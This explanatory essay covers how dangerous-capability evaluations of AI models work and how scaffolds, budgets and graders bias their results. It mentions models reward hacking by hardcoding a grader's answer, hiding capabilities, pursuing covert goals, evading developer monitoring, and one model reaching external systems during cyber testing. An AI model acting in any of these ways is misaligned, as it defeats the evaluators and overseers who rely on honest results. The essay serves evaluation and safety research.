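# Ideal-conditions and in-the-wild capability in AI risk evaluations, and how scaffolding biases the results

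## What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or building a biological weapon. The models tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, and especially the most capable ones, called frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control and pay for its own computing. The paper distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which look at whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. In a capability test, the evaluator assumes that someone might misuse the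 model or that it might act badly unprompted, and measures what it could do in those cases.

Developers test their own models, and they know the design and have the deepest access. Governments have set up institutes that do similar work, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models with leading American AI organisations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Nine countries and the European Union pool their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out shared guidance for independent testers. Some independent testers work very closely with developers. METR, for example, was given access to participating companies' most capable internal models, including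 the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform whether a developer starts, delays or halts a training run, whether it releases a model and with what guardrails, and how well it protects the model against theft. Company policies and some laws now tie such steps to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they place a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Events during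 a test can matter as much as the score. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

### One task from start to finish

A harmless example is the easiest way to see how these tests work. Suppose a small program reads a file of shop sales and prints the average sale, but crashes if the file contains a blank line. The model's task is to fix the program.

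The evaluator places the program and a sales file in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands cannot affect anything outside. The model then receives a prompt that describes the problem, lists the available tools (here a command line and a text editor) and explains how to hand in an answer. The model writes a line or two of reasoning, followed by a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that requests a command, in this case to run the program.

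A language model cannot run anything by itself. It needs a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it act in repeated steps. Many authors call it a harness. The scaffold recognises the model's request, carries it out in the sandbox, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. In the example, the scaffold returns an error message that points to a line of code. The model opens the file, edits the line, runs the program again, gets a sensible average and calls a tool named "submit". The grader, the procedure that decides whether the work counts as correct, then runs the repaired program on a second sales file that the model was never shown. The run scores 1 if the printed average is right and 0 otherwise.

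The cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result is called the ReAct loop, after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step $t$, the model chooses its next action based on the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the full record of past observations $o$ and actions $a$. *ReAct* expanded the set of possible actions to include thoughts. Unlike a command, a thought doesn't act on the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context so that later steps can build on it. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, this method beat systems trained specially for a text-based household game by 34 percentage points.

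That result comes from a much older generation of models, but the loop is still in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* documentation describes it as the most common design for agents (models that act in repeated steps with tools) and the baseline for judging more elaborate designs. The documentation adds that it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an alternative that does better across varied tasks.

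Even a plain ReAct scaffold involves design choices that could determine whether the sales program gets fixed. Models sometimes write that they will use a tool and then fail to call it. The institute's version responds with a message urging the model to continue, while other versions end the run. When a long run fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the scaffold may stop the run, delete older messages or replace them with a summary. By default the model can submit only one answer, but an evaluator can allow more. The scaffold then checks each answer with the grader and lets the model try again if it is wrong.

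The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt, measured in tokens, which are word fragments. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count everything the tested model takes in and puts out, including its reasoning. A scaffold of this kind feeds the growing record back to the model at every step, so a long run can use much of its budget on rereading. Published budgets vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues give typical figures of about 16,000 tokens for a set of medical questions and a million for a set of research-level mathematics problems, and they allowed between 5 and 30 million in their own tests.

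Graders also vary. Some run tests on the finished code, as in the example. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a common form of hacking test, the grader checks whether the model has found a hidden string of characters. When answers are long or open-ended, the evaluator often has a second language model mark them against a written rubric, and must then also check how well that model marks.

A real evaluation repeats all this many times, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's usual procedure. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small development set of tasks, then makes six independent runs at each task in a separate, larger test set, for about a thousand runs in total. The process takes at least one to two weeks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* draws on 6,390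 ReAct runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times.

### A score as one point of a function

What comes out at the end is usually a single percentage with a model's name beside it. A fuller way to write it is

**score = f(model, test conditions, task set)**

Test conditions are everything in the evaluation except the model and the task set: the scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts, feedback, obstacles, task format and grader. The task set, meaning the particular problems, is a separate variable in the formula because an evaluator can give a model the same problems under many different conditions. A published score is the function's value for one model, one task set and one set of conditions. If the sales-program task belonged to a set of a hundred and a model solved 60 of them, the 60% would apply to that model with a command line, one submission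 and a given token budget. Its score with ten submissions, or without the command line, would have to be measured separately.

Beth Barnes of METR said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas the evaluations METR has in mind are closer to a protocol, with rules for how to run the tasks and what to check before believing the result.

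A scaffold can change some models' scores more than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a score as B(M, H), for model M and harness H, and splits the variation in scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an interaction between them. For example, a scaffold that makes the model check its own work helps a model that is often wrongly confident more than a cautious one. Testing every model with the same scaffold therefore gives a fair ranking under that scaffold, but the order may change under another. The size of these effects in practice has to be measured, but the possibility of an interaction is enough to make a score hard to interpret when it is reported without the test conditions. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends that reports state at least the model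 version, the harness, the tools and their permissions, the rules for retries and time limits, and the computing environment.

In extreme cases, the score hardly depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in ComtradeBench, a test in which a model must download trade records from an unreliable source and clean them up. Two frontier models both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result automatically, which left the model with almost nothing to decide. The grader also checked the form of the submission but never compared the records with the true ones, so invented records earned the same mark as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues audited two other benchmarks as well. They found that the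 soundness of the grading varied between benchmarks, but that wherever they checked the scaffold's share of the work, the benchmark did not control for it. Three benchmarks are too few to show how common these faults are, but the ComtradeBench result shows that a high score does not require any ability from the model.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

For dangerous capabilities, the more familiar worry is that a model can do more than the test showed. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or further training to bring out what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives examples: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute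 cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that a test obtained and the score that the same model could reach with more or better elicitation. In terms of the formula, with the model and the tasks held fixed:

**elicitation gap = f(model, better conditions, task set) − f(model, test conditions, task set)**

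Nobody observes the first term in full. If an evaluator improves the scaffold and the score rises by ten points, the gap was at least ten points. But a gap may exist even when several improvements fail to raise the score, because evaluators may not have thought of the right one yet. This is partly why METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to measured scores, to allow for gains that later work on the same model might produce.

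A scaffold that does the task itself, as ComtradeBench's largely did, raises the score without drawing out any more of the model's capability. The highest attainable score is also not always what an evaluator needs to measure. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should elicit capability to the level their objective requires, which may be the upper limit or typical performance. The EU's Code of Practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the setting in which people will use the model. Matching likely misusers could well take a different amount of effort from matching the setting of use.

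### Three ways to score zero

In the sales program example, a score of 0 might mean that the model deleted the blank line from the sales file and left the program unchanged. The program would then run in the sandbox but crash on the grader's second file. The test exists to detect this kind of failure.

But the 0 could equally have come from the scaffold. To save space, it might cut every tool output to its last few lines, removing the part of the error message that identifies the fault. The model then repeatedly rewrites the wrong function until its token budget runs out. Or the model may have repaired the program correctly, but the grader marked it wrong because the program prints 12.5 and the grader accepts only the exact text "12.50".

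The table of results doesn't distinguish these cases, so evaluators have to read the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model wrote and what it got back. Guidelines from METR (2024) sort the failures found there into three groups. "Spurious" failures, which include all bugs, such as a faulty grader, have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. The evaluator should fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, and they stay in the score if they persist after an honest effort to fix them on the development tasks. "Tradeoffs" are failures whose fixes help on one task but may hurt on another. The shortened error message is probably a tradeoff, because the shortening that hid the fault can also keep a longer task within the context window. METR lets the evaluator either fix tradeoffs or leave them in the score after a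 reasonable attempt to fix them on the development tasks.

Sorting the failures takes judgement, and METR described its recommendations as informed guesses; no experiments had confirmed that the groups are natural ones. METR warns that its procedure will underestimate a model if evaluators miss failures that were easy to fix, and overestimate it if they excuse failures that were real. Reading only the failed runs would also bias the result, because every correction would raise the score. A score of 1 on the sales program might mean that the model had found the grader's second file and written that file's average directly into the code. METR therefore also searches its runs for reward hacks, in which a model earns the mark without doing the task, and has several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the score.

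## Capability under ideal conditions and capability in the wild

Correcting the spurious failures in a set of transcripts establishes what happened in the test, but not what the result means outside it. For example, a government that learns that a model solved 70% of a set of hacking exercises probably wants to know whether a criminal group could use the model against a hospital. Answering that question from the score requires further assumptions.

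Standard definitions of capability leave open which conditions to assume. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give nearly the same definition but add that the model would usually succeed "barring unfavorable background conditions". A tester can remove most of the many unfavourable conditions that real attackers face, so this proviso has at least two readings, which define different quantities to measure.

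### Two definitions

Ideal-conditions capability is what a model achieves when the set-up is as favourable to success as the evaluator can make it. With f standing for the score, as before:

**ideal(model, task set) = the highest value of f(model, c, task set) over all conditions c that the evaluator can arrange**

The definition excludes set-ups in which the scaffold does the task itself. It also depends on the evaluator and the date, because a richer evaluator, or the same one after a new technique appears, has more conditions to choose from. The model's true ceiling is its highest score under any conditions, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ideal-conditions capability can't exceed that ceiling and may fall well short of it.

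In-the-wild capability is what a given kind of user, or the model acting alone, achieves with the model against real obstacles:

**wild(model, a, o, t) = the probability that actor a, using the model against obstacles o, brings about the harm within period t**

Capability in the wild varies with the actor, the obstacles and the period. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes an actor by six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang writes that "Realism is an actor-relative property", and this applies even to small choices in a test. For example, whether five or a hundred attempts at a task is realistic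 depends on how long the actor can keep trying and who is paying.

The obstacles include the developer's safeguards, the target's defences and any physical work that the harm requires. A longer period gives the actor more time and lets better scaffolds and training methods become public. But defenders also use that time to repair weaknesses, so in-the-wild capability could fall as well as rise.

So no one can put a number on a model's real-world capability without specifying the three variables, and developers often leave out the actor. Of the twelve companies with published safety policies that Zhang surveyed, Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no threat actor for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 Magic, a coding company, described its actor in unusual detail, as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

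### One model in four hands

Suppose the 70% came from the developer's best set-up, with a command line, a well-tuned scaffold, a large token budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Four different actors then get access to the same model.

A novice with a chat window has none of that. The novice types the suggested commands by hand and pastes the errors back, so an untrained person becomes part of the scaffold. When the model offers two plausible next steps, the novice can't tell which is better. The public version of the model may also refuse, and the developer may be watching for misuse. The novice's chance of success may be close to zero even though the score was 70%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young list four ways in which a model inside a scaffold differs from the same model answering a short prompt: the information it receives, the actions open to it, its interaction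 with an environment, and its internal processing. They discuss how models tend to behave, but the same differences plausibly affect what models can do.

A skilled criminal group can build its own scaffold and spread its requests over many accounts. It can also give the model only the steps the model does well and have its members do the rest, which a test of the model working unaided doesn't allow. The group may therefore do better on some steps than the model did in the developer's test. But a hospital or bank may have staff who notice an intrusion and respond, and the exercises may have had no such staff. Criminals also vary widely. One of the five attacker tiers that Zhang takes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the tier above it covers whole crime syndicates.

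A state that has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model without monitoring and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of its own choosing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that attackers who hold the weights are in essentially the same position as evaluators. They add that outsiders can't easily judge a state's best efforts, because the information is classified. The state might arrange conditions that the developer couldn't, and the model would then do more in the wild than it did under the developer's ideal conditions. But a state with its own expert hackers might have little use for the model, because attacking directly may be easier unless the model brings new abilities, lower costs or large-scale automation. Researchers try to measure a model's uplift,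 meaning what it adds to the means an actor already has, in trials with human participants.

A model acting alone has no user to correct its mistakes or pay its bills, and it may have to get past its developer's monitoring. But it also doesn't depend on a person finding the right prompt. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned system, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, might use abilities that human evaluators failed to discover. The relevant period is then the whole time the model is in use.

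### Arguing from a failed test and from a passed one

Developers have mostly used capability tests to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes such inability arguments as the core of safety cases so far, a safety case being a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The claim is a strong one. As *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines it, inability means that the model could not perform the dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. In outline the argument runs:

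1. The model failed the test.
2. The test brought out at least as much from the model as anyone could in deployment.
3. The test tasks are no harder than causing the real harm.
4. So the model cannot cause the harm.

An ability argument starts from a success:

1. The model passed the test.
2. The test gave the model no help that real users lack.
3. The test tasks contain the real obstacles.
4. So the model can cause the harm.

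A claim that a model cannot do something covers every actor who might get hold of the model, so it is false if even one overlooked group can succeed. One successful actor is enough to show that the model can do it, but a careful report of that result would name the actor and the obstacles. It should also give the success rate. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that when the chance of success is low, a single success shows that the task is feasible but is weak evidence about a typical attempt.

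Each kind of distortion in a test undermines a particular premise:

| Feature of the test | Argument it damages | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Small token budget, few attempts, weak scaffold, refusals, or a model that hides what it can do | Inability | The test brought out as much as anyone could |
| The model must work unaided where a real user would step in, or must take a hard route when an easier one exists | Inability | The tasks are no harder than the harm |
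| The grader rejects correct work | Inability | The model failed |
| Hints, or oracle feedback (a signal that tells the model whether its answer is correct) | Ability | The model had no help that real users lack |
| No defenders, no alarms, simplified targets | Ability | The tasks contain the real obstacles |
| The grader accepts faked work | Ability | The model passed |

Whether a feature counts as a distortion depends on what the evaluator wants to show. Oracle feedback weakens a claim of ability but strengthens a claim of inability, because a model that fails even when told which answers are wrong will probably fail without that feedback. A tight token budget has the opposite effect, strengthening a claim of ability and weakening a claim of inability. A test with both a tight budget and undefended targets supports neither claim, because more computation might have prevented a failure and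 a defender might have prevented a success. Such tests are probably common, since Kapoor and colleagues observe that benchmarks both avoid the messiness of real tasks and run on low budgets.

The full inability argument has more premises. In the standard version, from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a red team (people who play the attacker) first identifies plans by which users or the AI system could cause unacceptable outcomes. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to carry out those plans. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at passing them, and the developer must show that such fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability. Two more premises concern the world outside the test. The model must stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during the deployment period, and the red team must be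 about as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the AI system are.

An outside review of a real case shows how hard these premises are to defend. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Severe harm would take both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests on proxy tasks indicated that the model didn't have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case as unusually explicit, but finds that DeepMind didn't say whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools (the actor), what "internal deployment" covered in a company of about 185,000 employees (the obstacles), or how long the conclusion would hold (the period).

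The six reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither event shows that Gemini could do the same, but nobody involved was hiding anything, which suggests that passing the stealth tests might have been harder than causing severe harm. The third premise rules this out. In May 2026 METR (2026) similarly concluded that Anthropic's report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

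### What people could get from a model, and what inputs might unlock

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two claims within the premise that the test brought out as much as anyone could. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do because something it meets in deployment "unlocks" behaviour that no test input triggered. The techniques overlap, but the danger comes from a person's effort in the cases of the novice, the criminals and the state, and from the model's own response to its circumstances when it acts alone.

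In both cases the developer replaces something it can't test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. Redwood Research calls this stand-in a bounding adversary. For human attackers the stand-in is a red team, which the developer judges mostly by comparing its labour and skill with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a given model, and are probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the dangerous result, the terrorists most likely can't either.

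A developer can approximate the model's worst behaviour by testing a version prompted or trained to behave as harmfully as it can. The developer might use a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with every request, and list the reasons why it might still underperform. Training would probably remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, because it would show up across many training examples, but a reluctance confined to the task under evaluation could survive. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself is a stronger method, but it can fail if the training examples come from people, because the model then learns to work as people do, which may not be how it works best. Redwood Research mentions that AI agents in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might have done worse.

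The comparison of labour and skill fails when attackers can draw on everyone else's work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers anywhere can write better scaffolds for it and find better ways to train it, and a malicious user can download the results. Redwood Research doubts that any stand-in a developer could assemble would match "the entirety of the ML research community". As partial remedies, it suggests that the developer forecast how much such methods will improve, or treat the deployment as a series of short periods in which little changes and repeat the tests as methods advance. The red team can keep up with a lone terrorist because both read the same papers, but only if it tests again after new papers appear.

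Repeating the tests helps only if the developer can still act on a bad result. It can add safeguards or withdraw the model while the weights stay on its own servers, but not after an open release or a theft. From then on, the period t has no end and the actor could be anyone.

### Can a test set an upper bound?

Redwood Research's definition of a capability evaluation includes setting an upper bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish one. In their view, a success proves that the model can do at least that much, but a failure shows that the model lacks the ability only if elicitation was as good as possible, and there is no principled way to tell whether it was. A new scaffold or more training could always turn the failure into a success.

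Their main example is from an earlier generation of models. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one type of memory error. With Project Naptime's new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. They also point to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material it reads during a task. A model that has only some parts of a dangerous skill might acquire the missing parts that way, so failing at a component today doesn't guarantee failing at the whole. They think more thorough testing would not remove the problem as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour.

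The view that tests set only a lower bound on capability now has wide support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026) calls the lower-bound view "a commonplace" and argues that the limit lies in the evaluator as well as the model, because an evaluator can certify only distinctions that it can perceive.

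A pass on a well-graded test is a lower bound on what the model can do under favourable conditions. It is also a lower bound on in-the-wild capability only if the test gave no unrealistic help and included the real obstacles. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge a version of this when they say a 60% score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on more questions from that set, while real tasks don't come from standard sets.

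The best reply to their denial of upper bounds is to estimate a bound without claiming certainty. In an online exchange titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a defender of evaluations agrees that nobody can prove a model will stay incapable under every future technique, but argues that evaluators could predict a range. After spending, say, $1 million and ten person-years on elicitation, they could estimate what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much effort would achieve, allowing for progress in methods. If the 95% upper bound of that estimate crossed an agreed level of capability, the developer would treat the model differently. Evaluators could compare old predictions with what later happened to judge how far to trust new ones. The sceptic in the exchange expected a much weaker process, in which experts would look at better tests and trend lines and form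 an overall impression that the risk was acceptable.

The reply replaces "nobody could ever do this with the model" with a claim like "a motivated actor who spends $1 million on improving the model over the next four years probably couldn't". This is one kind of in-the-wild claim, and many decisions need claims like it. Barnett and Thiergart grant part of this for misuse, where evaluators have to consider only what humans can elicit and can probably outperform amateurs. Ten person-years of failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability should also lower one's estimate of the danger more than a failed afternoon would. And a gap in testing is not evidence of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the limits of evaluations create uncertainty but "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists".

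The reply is much weaker for the remaining two actors, states and the model acting alone. Outsiders don't know a state's budget or methods well enough to determine the size of its effort. For the model acting alone, human spending may be the wrong measure altogether. Fine-tuning can recover many abilities that prompting misses, but, as Barnett and Thiergart say of attacks that no human has yet discovered, "We can't train on examples we don't have." A forecast from past improvements also assumes that methods will keep improving at about the same rate, so it would be most likely to miss a jump like the one from 5% to 71%. It seems that tests can bound misuse by defined groups over a limited period, with stated odds, while the weights are secure, but the case against upper bounds still holds outside those limits.

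### Aiming for the ceiling or for likely use

Evaluators have limited time, so they have to choose whether to focus on capability under ideal conditions or in the wild. The UK AI Security Institute says that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", and gives avoiding underestimates as a priority. One practical advantage is that if a model fails under better conditions than any likely misuser would have, evaluators can conclude that it would fail for all of them, without having to guess who they are. Kapoor and colleagues add that abilities seen only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread, so finding them early gives institutions time to prepare. In their own trial, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention and at a cost of about $1,000. They let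 people help with incidental obstacles to see what the agent could do at its best.

However, a high capability ceiling doesn't show how much harm to expect, because it doesn't distinguish a danger that any subscriber could bring about from one that requires a team of engineers and many attempts. These dangers call for different safeguards. A developer that treated every ceiling result as within reach of all users would also restrict a good deal of harmless use.

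Estimating likely use avoids this problem but requires facts about misusers that are often missing. A policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Zhang identifies as Microsoft's, says that evaluators should extrapolate from the resources spent on elicitation to those available to the relevant actors. The reviewers gave it 75% on this criterion and noted that it could describe those resources in more detail. An evaluator who is free to define them can assume a weak attacker and get a reassuring result. Official guidance tends to call for estimates of both likely use and capability under ideal conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's Code of Practice requires methods that minimise under-elicitation as well as match likely misusers and the setting of use. The UK AI Security Institute likewise uses elicitation experiments to relate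 a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different malicious actors.

The two aims conflict less if evaluators pursue them in order. They should first make a serious attempt to measure the ceiling, because a low result provides reassurance with the least effort and makes a detailed study of attackers largely unnecessary. If the result is high, testing again with a better scaffold adds little, and evaluators should instead estimate what particular actors could do. Open-weight releases are an exception. The developer can't revise its decision when stronger actors or better methods appear, so the ceiling and its forecast growth should still matter most.

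Tests of maximum capability no longer provide reassurance for a growing number of models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first. Once systems crossed dangerous thresholds, developers would instead have to argue that the capabilities would not be used to do unacceptable harm. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

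## How much the scaffold changes a score

An evaluator trying to measure the most a model can do needs to know how much a better scaffold might raise its score. If a better scaffold rarely added more than a point or two, a plain ReAct loop would be enough for most tests, and a failed test would be fairly strong evidence that the model lacked the ability. Studies that change only the scaffold, keeping the model and tasks fixed, disagree widely. Some detect no difference, while *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six open-source scaffolds in which one lightweight model's success rate varied by up to 44 percentage points. Much of the disagreement has identifiable causes, one of which is that a fault in the weaker scaffold can produce a large gap.

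### The first estimates

In 2024 METR tried to separate what a developer's training adds to a model from what scaffolding adds. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that require web research, none of which it had used to develop its agents. In the simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 solved about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions and use tools, solved 30%. METR then gave that version a better scaffold, with tools for browsing and file editing, better prompts, and a second model that rated eight possible actions at each step and chose the best. The success rate rose to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of six points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

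METR took this as tentative evidence that scaffolding does not easily transform a model already well trained to act as an agent. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. It also lacked full access to the model's weights and did not try some obvious techniques, so the gain it measured from its own scaffolding may be too low.

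The same study showed that a scaffold can easily lower a score. With the same model, two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. The LangChain version performed very poorly until METR replaced its code for shortening long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. If someone had used the unrepaired version as a baseline, they would have measured a large gain from "better scaffolding", but most of it would have come from fixing this fault.

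A year later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported a much larger gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% in a simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use that model. The comparison was not controlled, because the top scaffolds tended to use more computation per task and many had knowledge of the benchmark built in, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. METR had built its scaffolds without reference to its test tasks, which probably explains much of the difference between its 8-point gain and this 29-point one. The larger figure may be the better guide to narrow misuse, because an attacker with one goal can write a scaffold for that goal alone.

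### Coding products against plain scaffolds

Claude Code and Codex are the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to customers, and each company has tuned its product for its own models. In February 2026 METR tested the common expectation that these products would do much better than the general-purpose scaffolds that evaluators use. It compared the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with that of the same model in ReAct, and the time horizon of GPT-5 in Codex with that of the same model in Triframe. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the top-rated one.

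Neither difference was statistically significant. METR resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked its own set-up for faults by reading transcripts where the products had done much worse than the plain scaffolds. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and re-scored them. Giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its result.

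The transcripts suggest why the products did not score higher. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. People mostly use these products interactively and correct them along the way, whereas METR's tasks had no human input.

METR concluded only that the difference was probably not huge. Its versions of the two products were still rough, and a variant of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in it. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so the baseline for each model already used the better of METR's two usual scaffolds. The result shows that one well-matched scaffold can equal another, but not how much a poorly matched one would have lowered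 the score.

Tests of later models gave similar results for the developers' products. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four adaptable scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. It also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 5 on two of the three sets, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them.

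### A gap of 28 points and its confounds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) measured scaffold effects under controlled conditions, registering the hypotheses before collecting data. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions, drawn from two difficulty levels, with every combination of five models and three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The first scaffold was plain ReAct. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out.

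On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the three-role scaffold and 56% in ReAct, the largest gap in the study. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the same questions.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software error disrupted. Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, mostly when Opus or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working in one of the two structured scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus falls to 14 points, which is probably too low because neither the model nor the design of the scaffold caused the failures. But 28 may be too high, because the error arose when the model fetched web pages. Leaving out the affected runs may therefore have removed some of the harder questions from the structured scaffolds' results but not from ReAct's.

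ReAct also had an interactive web browser, while the structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct tests the tools as well as the loop. In Starace's statistical model, the two structured scaffolds, which had identical tools, helped Opus by similar amounts, so the tools could account for much of its gain over ReAct. For other models, the structure seems to have mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% of the harder questions when it planned first and 75% in the three-role scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Anthropic models, answered 23% of the easier questions when it had to plan first, well below its score in either of the other scaffolds.

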